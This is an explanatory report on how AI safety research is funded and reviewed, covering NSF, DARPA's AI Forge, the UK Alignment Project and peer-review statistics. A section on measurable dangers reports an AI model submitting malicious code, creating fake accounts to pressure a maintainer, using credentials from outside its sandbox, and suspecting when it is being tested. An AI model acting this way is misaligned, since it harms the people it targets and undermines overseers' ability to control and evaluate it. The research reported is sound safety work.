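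Recent research gives some reason to think that what today's AI models learn in one setting can carry over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained older versions of the company's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though advising on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

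When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits. A reviewer who saw only the test score would have thought the training had worked. Close resemblance between training and test therefore does not guarantee that a result will hold elsewhere, and may even hide that it does not.

Anthropic's own researchers do not regard the problem as solved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' evidence that broad transfer is possible. On balance, the two accounts support trusting a stand-in only after someone has checked the result in a setting that the team did not use to develop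 its method.

The team in the example could do this with fairly little work. It could develop the method on programming and law, then ask outsiders to choose problems in a third field, such as medicine, and run the experiment once without adjusting anything. This would test transfer between subjects, but the team's claim is about transfer between generations of models. To test that, it could fix the method at the start of the project and try it on a model released in the third year.

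A failure on the stand-in is often more informative than a success. If the method stops working when the gap grows from 30 to 40 points, few people would rely on it for a larger gap. But it might still work with later models, because the second copy of the model, which looks for faults, also becomes more capable with each generation and might find mistakes that an earlier copy missed.

### Dangers that became measurable

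Since NSF wrote its call, several dangers that were then largely conjecture have appeared in existing models, including deliberate sabotage. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and given it internet access. AISI says no harm resulted.

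*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. But when the researchers asked the model separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Reviewers should therefore be wary of proposals that measure a model's values only by asking it questions.

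Researchers can also measure how often a model goes beyond the limits set for it. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security (2026).

The lower figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. This used to be a theoretical objection to experiments like the one in the example proposal. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Reviewers can now ask a team to record how often its model says it suspects a test and whether its answers differ when it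 does, although a model may have suspicions it doesn't express.

Other dangers still cannot be tested. No experiment can show how a system far more capable than every human expert would respond to supervision, because no such system exists. Researchers can give a model a fake opportunity to seize control of something important, but they cannot safely give it a real one. They also cannot observe how often sabotage in a test would lead to disaster in the real world, where other people and AI systems would respond. Of the three things that may be hypothetical in a proposal, the harmful behaviour has become easier to study, but its ultimate consequences and the remedy's effect on much stronger systems are nearly as uncertain as before.

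As models advance, NSF's old requirement for tests on working systems excludes fewer proposals about future AI, even though its wording stays the same. In 2023, a team worried about AI breaking out of a sandbox might have had to build an artificial example to test, whereas in 2026 it can experiment on a model that has actually broken out. The requirement still favours proposals about the dangers that appear first.

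### After the programme

NSF has archived the programme, and the programme's NSF page lists no successor. The closest thing to one is AI Forge, which NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, announced in June 2026. AI Forge covers understanding what happens inside AI models, keeping them under control, and defending against attack. Defence against attack was out of scope in 2023.

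AI Forge addresses future AI more openly than the earlier programme did. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which sets out the programme's research questions, includes the aim of preparing for human control over "future, more capable AI systems". Researchers are to design sandboxes on the assumption that the AI inside may be untrustworthy. Another research question, close to that of the example proposal, is how to evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery when they surpass human experts. One possible answer is to use AI to help with the evaluation, in which case researchers must also test whether the AI evaluators are reliable.

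DARPA is also more sceptical about testing than NSF was in 2023. It says that results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, partly because capable agents can learn that they are being tested. It wants evaluators to intervene in a system and change its surroundings instead of only watching it. It plans to revise its list of questions every six months, which should help because a danger that is speculative when a grant starts can become measurable before the grant ends.

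The example team would still have difficulty fitting DARPA's AI Forge programme. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) gives an expected range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, for one year at most, but the team's plan takes three years. The programme is also for national security and for American universities. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, and a forum of universities, companies and government bodies will choose and manage the projects, according to the programme's page, *AI Forge*. The next step is a call for short abstracts, leading to a first "Pitch Day", according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

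In 2026 the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the *Super Intelligence* section now on NSF's website does not mean that NSF has started a programme on superhuman AI.

A team applying to NSF today would also face a different review process. NSF's memo to staff, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), attributes a backlog of proposals to a 43-day government shutdown and a smaller workforce. It lowers the usual minimum from three reviews to two, and allows one of the two to come from NSF's own staff if a programme officer cannot get enough outside reviews. Programme officers may now recommend an award without a panel discussion. They can also set aside a proposal with low scores, and panel members can no longer insist on discussing it, though ERC panel members still can.

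The shortage of reviewers is likely to affect AI safety in particular. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that an NSF official described difficulty finding reviewers for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies. The agency plans to start addressing the shortage by revising its conflict-of-interest rules.

Other changes may help unusual proposals. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced experiments with "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject. Stone, who is running NSF while it has no director, also promised more milestone-based funding and more grants of five years or longer. NSF already offers the longer grants under its August 2026 calls for basic research, which are worth over $1.5 billion.

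The example team's most practical first step at NSF might be an EAGER grant, which funds early, untested ideas. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limit for these grants from $300,000 to $400,000 over at most two years. That would pay for a smaller version of the main experiment, with perhaps two supervisors instead of a whole series. The team could then use results from an actual system to apply for a larger grant.

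## How the UK Alignment Project chose 60 of more than 800 applications

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with UKRI among its partners. It did not require applicants to propose an experiment on a working system, whereas NSF returned large AI safety proposals unread if they lacked one. AISI explained in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between near-term and long-term benefits. A team could therefore ask for up to £1 million, and occasionally more, to prove theorems about systems not yet built.

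More unusually, every shortlisted team could work with an expert to improve its proposal before a separate panel judged it.

### Where most applications failed

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If there were exactly 800 applications, the success rates were

first stage: 101 ÷ 800 = 13 per cent

second stage: 60 ÷ 101 = 59 per cent

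overall: 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5 per cent

The first and last figures are upper limits because there were more than 800 applications. With 880, they would be about 11 and 7 per cent.

All but 41 of the unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, when AISI had the least information about them. At that stage, each application contained up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on results and timetable, and 200 on the budget, with a list of the team's five most relevant publications or other outputs. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback. The ERC makes a larger share of its rejections late in the process, since only about a quarter of the applicants it interviews can expect a grant.

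The UK AI Security Institute planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September 2025, a week after the deadline. Unless reviewers started early, they had to review more than 110 applications a day to meet that date. Reviewers working that fast may prefer proposals that resemble work they already know, and 500 words leave applicants little room to explain an unfamiliar danger.

The high success rate at the second stage has two likely causes. AISI told applicants that it would shortlist the proposals most likely to win funding, so it had already removed most of the doubtful ones. The fund also grew from £15 million to £27 million. At the average of about £450,000 per project, the original sum would have paid for 33 projects, a third of the shortlist. The other 27 were probably funded only because partners joined after the launch.

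The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Alignment researchers may be concentrated in a few places, or applicants elsewhere may have been less familiar with what AISI wanted.

### Five questions for the example proposal

AISI assessed whether each outline was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver the work with its budget.

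To count as relevant, a proposal had to fit the fund's objectives and define its problem well. The example proposal would have been close to AISI's main interests. AISI says in its research agenda that many of its questions concern scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes. The team would still have had to explain how catching wrong answers prevents dangerous actions, perhaps with the example of an AI system that hides a flaw in a power station's software.

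On feasibility, AISI asked whether the research plan had clear objectives, a method, and a realistic schedule and budget, and whether the team had thought about what might go wrong. Expecting superhuman AI only in the distant future therefore gave a reviewer no reason to mark a team down on feasibility.

The team wants three years, which would have been a difficulty because AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general and only 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. A two-year version would cost about £670,000 at the same rate of spending, but the team would be unable to try the method on a model released in the third year, which was the best test of whether results carry over to later systems.

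Innovation would probably have been the hardest criterion to meet. AISI wanted proposals to go beyond incremental improvements, and reviewers who work on debate would have seen at once that rewarding one model for finding another's faults is not new. The team could have presented its measurements as the new part, because a careful record of how supervision gets worse as the gap in ability grows would be useful even if the method was familiar.

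To be actionable, a proposal needed tangible results that somebody could use. This is hard for work on a hypothetical hazard, because nobody can install a safeguard in a system that does not exist. But the team could publish its code, its test problems, and a graph showing how large the gap can get before supervisors miss too many errors. A company could consult the graph before relying on people to check a new model's work.

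The last question, about the team, put some newcomers at a disadvantage. AISI invited researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply, but it warned career changers that they were less likely to win funding without relevant expertise and a record of successful work. For example, a psychologist who had studied human judgement experimentally for 20 years would have been a stronger candidate than a programmer who had just discovered the subject.

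AISI required successful applications to pass on all five criteria, although it also told applicants that it would judge the outlines "holistically". A strict version of the rule is hard on uneven proposals. Suppose the example proposal has a 90 per cent chance of passing on each of four criteria and a 50 per cent chance on innovation, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of passing on all five is

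0.9⁴ × 0.5 = 0.33

or 33 per cent. If reviewers averaged the scores instead, four strong answers could make up for one weak one. Speculative proposals are probably more uneven than most, because the features that make them original can also make them hard to put to use. The ERC's rule for its first step, under which one enthusiastic reader can get a proposal discussed, suits them better.

### Research sponsors

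The experts who help applicants, whom AISI calls research sponsors, also reviewed the first-stage outlines. AISI then assigned one to each shortlisted team according to the team's subject. Each team and its sponsor had four weeks to revise the proposal, though AISI expected most to need about three.

A sponsor could advise on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and made a final check before the team submitted the full application. The sponsors also worked on each proposal's "theory of change", its account of how the research would lead to a real benefit. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the applications and advised a selection board, which made the decisions. Each partner in the fund could also score proposals by its own criteria.

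AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent three weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund also provides sponsors, usually for about two weeks.

The arrangement helps newcomers most. For example, an economist might write a clever proposal that assumes developers can specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. A sponsor could explain that much of alignment research exists because they can't, and the economist could rework the proposal around that problem. If the proposal had no sponsor, a reviewer might reject it as naive, and the field would lose the economist.

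Sponsors can also fix technical faults in time. For instance, a sponsor might warn the example team that two copies of the same model can share blind spots. At the ERC, the team could not answer that objection until the interview.

The main risk is that proposals converge on the sponsors' views. Suppose a sponsor who advises ten teams wrongly believes that future models will always reason in text that people can read. The sponsor could introduce that error into ten proposals, whereas an applicant with the same belief would affect only one. If the panel's members share the belief, they may not notice the error. Sponsors also helped to choose the shortlist, so proposals they found implausible may never have reached the panel.

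AISI took some precautions against a narrow range of topics. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It also invited proposals on questions outside its list. But a sponsor can also influence how a team studies its question, and this influence is probably strongest where AISI's researchers have firm views. A sponsor who knows little about auction theory will leave most of the economist's method alone, while the example team, working on a subject AISI knows well, might face much more pressure to adopt its sponsor's preferred kind of debate.

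The help seems worth the risk for newcomers, who would otherwise probably be rejected for a mistake they could have corrected. Experienced alignment researchers need the help less and have more independent ideas to lose. AISI could limit the damage by showing the panel each team's original outline next to the revised proposal. Outside researchers with access to both versions of the 101 shortlisted proposals could measure whether the proposals had become more alike.

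Sponsors stay involved after the award, typically through monthly calls, which AISI may use to judge progress. The advocacy bias that kept sponsors off the panel could also affect these judgements, because a sponsor may be slow to admit that a plan they helped write is not working.

### Three of the funded projects

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a largely theoretical project on mechanism design, the study of rules that get self-interested people to produce the result the designer wants. A standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at £1,000 gains nothing by bidding less, because a lower bid would not reduce the price they pay and might lose them the painting.

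Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to find similar rules for AI systems. They are particularly interested in memory, because people can design an AI system to forget. For instance, an owner could erase a model's memory between two inspections of the same program. The model could not adjust its second answer to match its first, so a difference between the two might expose a mistake or a lie.

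A theorem about such rules would apply to any system that met its assumptions, however capable. More capable systems may fit the theory better than present ones, since economists usually assume that the people in their models reason well about their own interests. But no theorem can establish that a future AI will have stable interests, so a reviewer who has checked the mathematics may still doubt that it will describe such a system.

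An experimental project at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen studies models that recognise when they are being tested. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping have two years of funding for five full-time researchers. They plan to measure how well models can tell a test from real use and find ways to reduce this awareness, and they will publish their tools. The problem has become more pressing since they won the grant, because newer models such as Mythos 5.2 often consider that they may be in a test.

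The project could show how far a model's suspicion distorts its test results. If a model broke its rules in 1 per cent of ordinary tests but in 10 per cent once researchers had reduced its suspicion, the ordinary tests would have understated the rate tenfold. The team could not promise that its tools would keep working, because a later model might hide its suspicion from them. Even so, reviewers of the example proposal could ask its team to run the experiment with and without reducing the model's suspicion.

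Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust an AI model during training. Two training runs can produce models that score equally well but behave differently in new situations, and developers cannot easily predict which they will get. An ordinary optimiser works roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction until it settles in a valley. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and continues to move. Physicists can calculate how likely such a ball is to be in each part of the landscape.

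The Stanford team will test whether this works for modern AI models at a useful scale, and whether it can steer training towards safer outcomes. The first test can clearly fail, since the method may be too slow. The second is more speculative, because even a perfect forecast of where training will end helps little unless somebody can tell which of the possible models are safe. But if the method succeeds, developers could apply it to systems they have not yet trained, so it may be more likely to last than a safeguard fitted to one model.

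### Earlier grants for problems closer to hand

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, dealt with society rather than with the models themselves. AISI opened it in October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, to prepare infrastructure and institutions such as hospitals, courts and the media for advanced AI. AISI wrote in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that it wanted this research to start "before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed".

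Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the scheme had an initial budget of £4 million, exactly enough for the planned 20 grants of £200,000. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the scheme looked only two to five years ahead, and proposals had to be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". The Alignment Project later used the same four criteria and added a fifth about the team.

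| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make society more resilient to AI | Make AI systems do what people intend |
| Usual maximum grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Length | 12 months | 6 to 24 months recommended |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Who reviewed them first | More than 150 outside reviewers | AISI's research sponsors |
| Shortlisted | 82 (at most 27%) | 101 (at most 13%) |
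| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | At most 6.7% | At most 7.5% |

Applicants had similar overall chances in the two schemes, but different people made the largest cut. EPSRC and Innovate UK, both part of UKRI, ran the review for the systemic grants. They relied on reviewers from outside UKRI and AISI to choose the shortlist, but reserved the right to choose part of it by lottery. An expert panel then assessed the 82 remaining proposals, and AISI made the final selection, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel.

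AISI's research sponsors reviewed the outlines. They presumably knew more about alignment than a typical outside reviewer, but AISI rejected most applicants without an outside opinion. That is a real loss for research that depends on disputed assumptions about future AI. A few outside readers at the first stage could have provided some independent scrutiny, though the review would probably have taken longer than a week.

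The systemic grants went mostly to problems that a reviewer can easily picture. The Alan Turing Institute received one to study how AI-generated disinformation could cause public disorder after a security incident. Another went to the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a partner for work on AI in highly hazardous workplaces. Some grants funded work on more distant risks. Researchers at Edinburgh and King's College London, for example, are studying how AI agents compete and cooperate. Such agents might learn to collude without being designed to, as when two shops' pricing programs both learn to keep prices high because doing so is profitable.

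The example proposal would have been outside the scope of the systemic grants, because it aims to make a model's work easier to check. It also costs five times the maximum. The same team might have won £200,000 to study how often law firms miss errors in AI-written documents, and whether a second check would help. That study would not depend on assumptions about superhuman AI, but it would provide less evidence about how to supervise it.

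### UKRI's priorities and the next round

Alignment has a small place in UKRI's own AI strategy, published in February 2026. AI is UKRI's largest targeted investment area for 2026 to 2030, according to *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. UKRI plans to spend more than £1.6 billion on AI. Even if UKRI had paid for the whole Alignment Project, the £27 million would be less than 2 per cent of that sum.

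The strategy's foreword names alignment once, in a list of issues that also includes environmental impact and malicious use. Safety research comes under "responsible and trustworthy AI", one of six priority areas, together with explaining AI decisions and reducing bias. By 2031, UKRI wants to see demonstrably safe, fair and accountable AI systems in regulated sectors. This is closer to NSF's 2023 programme than to AISI's call. UKRI also wants its networks to help bring about "transformative AI", which AISI warns people may not be able to control.

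UKRI's recent awards and calls follow the same priorities. In June 2026, UKRI announced £60 million for two laboratories, one working on open-source AI for widely available hardware and the other on AI that can learn without huge data centres. The first call in its new flagship AI programme offers up to £10 million for research on explainable AI, which UKRI hopes will also improve safety and reliability. The example team could argue that its work fits that call because breaking a solution into small steps helps people understand it. Otherwise it would have to enter one of EPSRC's open competitions, against proposals from every other area of computer science.

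AISI had planned a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026. By August, the project's website said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. In October, the government announced another £120 million for AISI, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. That could easily pay for another round, but the government justified its spending on AI security mainly by citing threats already emerging, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

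AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round, but those rejected at the first stage would not know which of the five criteria they had failed.

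## How reviewers' scores become a decision

A funder needs a rule for turning reviews into a decision to fund or reject a proposal. The rule matters most when reviewers disagree, as they probably would about the example proposal.

Suppose four reviewers mark two proposals from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the funder can afford only one of them. Proposal A is a solid plan for making existing models slightly more reliable, and all four reviewers give it a 4. Proposal B is the example proposal. Two specialists give it a 5, a statistician who distrusts the extrapolation gives it a 3, and a reviewer who thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy gives it a 2. The averages are

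A: (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 4.0

B: (5 + 5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3.75

### Five rules for the same scores

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The proposal with the highest mean score wins | A |
| Panel ranking | Reviewers discuss the proposals and put them in order | Depends on the discussion |
| Staff discretion | A programme officer reads the reviews and may depart from the scores | Depends on what the officer makes of the objections |
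| Champion | One enthusiastic reviewer can secure an award | B |
| Partial lottery | Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and a draw decides among the rest | Either, with equal chances, if both qualify |

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) write in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically use a simple average of reviewers' scores. They point out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks, so averaging puts them at a disadvantage. The type of average can matter too. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, would raise B to (5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4, tying it with A.

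A panel that ranks proposals, as at the ERC, hears the reasons behind the scores. The specialists might convince the statistician that the tests with progressively weaker supervisors deal with the extrapolation, or the statistician might convince them that they overlooked a problem. Whether B is funded then depends partly on who argues well.

An NSF programme officer can ask what the 2 means. If the reviewer found nothing wrong with the experiment and only doubts that superhuman AI will exist, the officer may give the mark little weight. The officer can also consider what else NSF is funding, since an agency with plenty of safe projects can afford a risky one. But an officer who shares the sceptic's view can drop B just as easily. (ARIA gives its programme directors even more freedom.)

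NSF is trying out a champion rule called "Golden Tickets", under which B needs only one of its two admirers, while A may lose because no reviewer is excited about it. Tickets probably work best when they are scarce, because a reviewer with one ticket and 20 proposals has to think hard about where to use it. A champion rule also gives a biased reviewer more power than any other rule here. A reviewer who wants to help a former colleague can move an average score only a little, but can use a ticket to win the colleague a grant outright.

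The case for champions assumes that divisive proposals more often lead to important results. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested this on 227 biomedical projects that had won grants between 1999 and 2006. Projects with better average scores later earned more citations, but disagreement among the reviewers made no difference. The test was somewhat unfair to divisive proposals because the funder had chosen the 227 from 2,063 applications by their average scores. Most proposals like B would have been rejected and therefore left out of the study.

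### How often a fresh panel would reverse the order

Proposal A leads B by only 0.25 points, and with four reviewers that could easily be luck. Suppose 0.25 is the true gap, meaning the average gap if every qualified person scored both proposals. Suppose also that individual scores vary around each proposal's true score with a standard deviation of 1. The funder now sends both proposals to four new reviewers.

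The mean of four independent scores varies less than a single score does:

1 ÷ √4 = 0.5

The gap between A and B is the difference between two such means, so its standard deviation is

√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

The order reverses if chance moves the gap by more than 0.25 in B's favour, which is

0.25 ÷ 0.71 = 0.35 standard deviations

On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, a shift at least that large in one particular direction happens about 36 per cent of the time. With the two reviews that NSF now accepts, the figure is 40 per cent, and with ten it is 29 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent, the funder would need about 87 reviewers per proposal.

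The calculation makes panels look slightly worse than they are when their members read both proposals, because a strict reviewer lowers both scores and the strictness cancels out in the comparison.

Averaging scores treats disagreement as random error, which may be wrong for proposals about future AI. Suppose reviewers belong to two camps of equal size. Those who take the hazard seriously give proposal B a 5, the others give it 2.5, and everyone gives proposal A a 4. B's average across all reviewers is 3.75, a score no reviewer gave it. If the funder picks four reviewers at random, B beats A only when at least three of them take the hazard seriously, which happens 31 per cent of the time. With a hundred reviewers, B would almost always lose, but the funder would mainly have learned how many reviewers take the hazard seriously.

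### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and compared the scores and written critiques. The reviewers showed no agreement on the quality of the applications, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

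This test was hard because the reviewers had to tell excellent proposals from good ones. All 25 applications had won NIH funding, some immediately and the rest after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*.

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. It ranges from 0, when none of the variation comes from those differences, to 1, when reviewers agree perfectly. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies that found values from 0.00 to 0.50, and several of those studies covered only the better applications. Other researchers who used the full range of applications found values of 0.6 or more.

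Reliability figures from two funders' own records fall in between. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives 0.18 to 0.37 for nine NSF programmes and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. These figures are for the average of several reviewers' scores, so a single reviewer's score is less reliable. For an average with reliability R, the ratio R ÷ (1 − R) grows in proportion to the number of reviewers. NSF's highest figure gives a ratio of 0.37 ÷ 0.63 = 0.59, and a respectable reliability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. NSF would therefore need almost seven times as many reviewers to raise its highest figure to 0.8.

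Reviewers are better at recognising weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Chance explains part of the difference, since two reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree on most rejections anyway.

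*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which those with worse scores had fewer citations and patents. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that nearly all of the predictive power came from the top 2 per cent of scores. Between the top 2 and the top 20 per cent, scores were hardly better than chance at predicting which grants would do well. NIH usually sets its cutoff for funding somewhere in the top 10 to 20 per cent, so it makes its closest decisions in a range where scores barely predict success.

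*Applicants as reviewers* describes a recent trial that put the same proposals through two complete processes. In one, applicants reviewed one another's proposals, which were then selected by the trimmed mean of their scores. In the other, a conventional panel made the selection. The applicants' scores selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, but only three were on both lists. Nine of the applicants' ten choices had also made the panel's shortlist, so the disagreement was mostly about which of the respectable proposals should win.

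In a survey reported in *Can’t We Do Better?*, more than half of the researchers thought that if two panels each chose 20 of the same 100 proposals, they would disagree on at least half of the winners.

Some schemes do better. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement between reviewers in a large EU fellowship and training programme, even before they had talked to one another. A group of experts, usually three, assessed each proposal on its own rather than comparing many proposals on one panel.

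It is hard to predict where reviewers will disagree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* Most of the factors they studied, which included the reviewers' experience and expertise, the field of research, and how similar the reviewers were to one another, had little effect on disagreement. A funder therefore probably cannot eliminate disagreement by choosing its reviewers more carefully.

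The plan for the Norwegian study, *Factors associated with inter-rater agreement in grant peer review*, notes that some disagreement is desirable because no reviewer knows a whole field. The statistician who gave B a 3 may have seen a real problem that both specialists missed.

### Agreement on AI safety proposals

The studies above are mostly about medicine or science in general. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) offer rare evidence on AI safety in *TASTE*. To test whether AI models can judge research proposals, they first had to find out what experienced researchers think.

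Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety reviewed 135 proposals written by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, on questions drawn mostly from real research proposals. Four researchers marked each proposal from 1 to 5, split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and then marked it again.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. After the discussions, the figure for all preferences was 49 per cent, so talking did not bring the two pairs closer overall. Agreement rose, to 68 per cent, only for the minority of preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

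Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest cases, in which a researcher was confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. Both figures describe easy choices, and A and B would have been excluded because they were a quarter of a point apart on average.

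The recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will carry over or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different views of importance, novelty and practicality, or of how to weigh them | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
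| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Differing expectations about techniques and future AI caused more of the disagreements than any other factor, even though all ten researchers already worked in the field. A panel of general computer scientists would probably disagree more. But misreadings, confusing text and unfamiliarity with earlier work together caused about a third of the disagreements, and a funder can reduce these. A short discussion between reviewers would catch many of them, as would letting applicants correct factual mistakes, which UKRI already does.

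Ten researchers are a small sample, and they worked fast. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* put the time at about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which fits the schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals. Reviewers with a full day for each proposal might agree more, though some AISI reviewers may have had to work nearly as fast on the Alignment Project's 500-word outlines.

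### When reviewers see one another's scores

Many funders let reviewers discuss proposals or read one another's comments before giving a final mark. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects the marks in two real grant competitions at an American medical school. The competitions had 369 reviewers and 97 proposals.

Each reviewer first marked a proposal alone. Most then saw a range of scores, supposedly from other experts, and could change their own. The researchers had in fact made up these scores, so a low one did not mean that anybody had found a flaw. Reviewers who saw lower scores than their own cut their mark by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised it by only 0.45. (The scales ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other.)

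Reviewers' starting marks complicate this comparison, because those who had given very high marks were mostly shown lower scores, and those who had given very low marks were mostly shown higher ones. Reviewers who had started in the middle of the scale could have been shown either. Among them, the difference almost vanished in the simplest analysis: they cut their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The difference was larger when Lane and colleagues compared reviewers who had started from the same mark (0.66 against 0.50), and largest when they compared changes made by the same reviewer (0.91 against 0.51). Criticism probably does weigh more than praise, but how much more is uncertain.

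Reviewers in the second competition also explained their decisions. Those who had seen low scores often went back to the proposal and found new faults in it, while those who had seen similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they stood by their judgement.

Proposal B would be hurt mainly by the drop in its two top marks. If, after reading one another's reviews, the two specialists each lower their scores by 0.6 points and the two critics each raise theirs by 0.4, the scores become 4.4, 4.4, 3.4 and 2.4. The average falls only from 3.75 to 3.65, but B no longer has a 5 from anyone and may have lost its champion. A funder that wants champions should therefore ask for them before reviewers see one another's marks.

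Discussion can also make separate panels disagree more. Pier et al. (2017) studied how discussion in NIH panel meetings may make the results of review less reliable. The members of a panel move closer together, but different panels move towards different conclusions, so a proposal's chances depend more on which panel reviews it. The 49 per cent figure in *TASTE* fits this pattern because it also compares people who had not talked to each other.

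Lane's experiment used fictitious low scores, but in a real review the critic may be right, which is still a good reason to let reviewers talk. If the statistician has noticed that the reference answers in B's experiment are unreliable, the specialists ought to lower their marks. Reviewers could exchange their reasons without the scores, which would let them correct mistakes with less pressure to agree, but none of these studies tried that.

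### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but cannot reliably rank good ones, a funder could have them eliminate the weaker applications and then choose among the rest at random. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that the group behind the NIH experiment recommended this.

The cost is smaller than it sounds. In the earlier calculation, a panel of four would pick the better of A and B about 64 per cent of the time, and a draw would do so 50 per cent of the time. The better proposal is only a quarter of a point better, so by drawing lots the funder gives up on average

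(0.64 − 0.50) × 0.25 = 0.035 points

on a five-point scale. In return it saves the time the panel would have spent arguing. It also stops telling applicants that they lost on merit when they may have lost by luck. If the proposals are further apart, the cost rises quickly, so the draw should include only those that reviewers really cannot separate.

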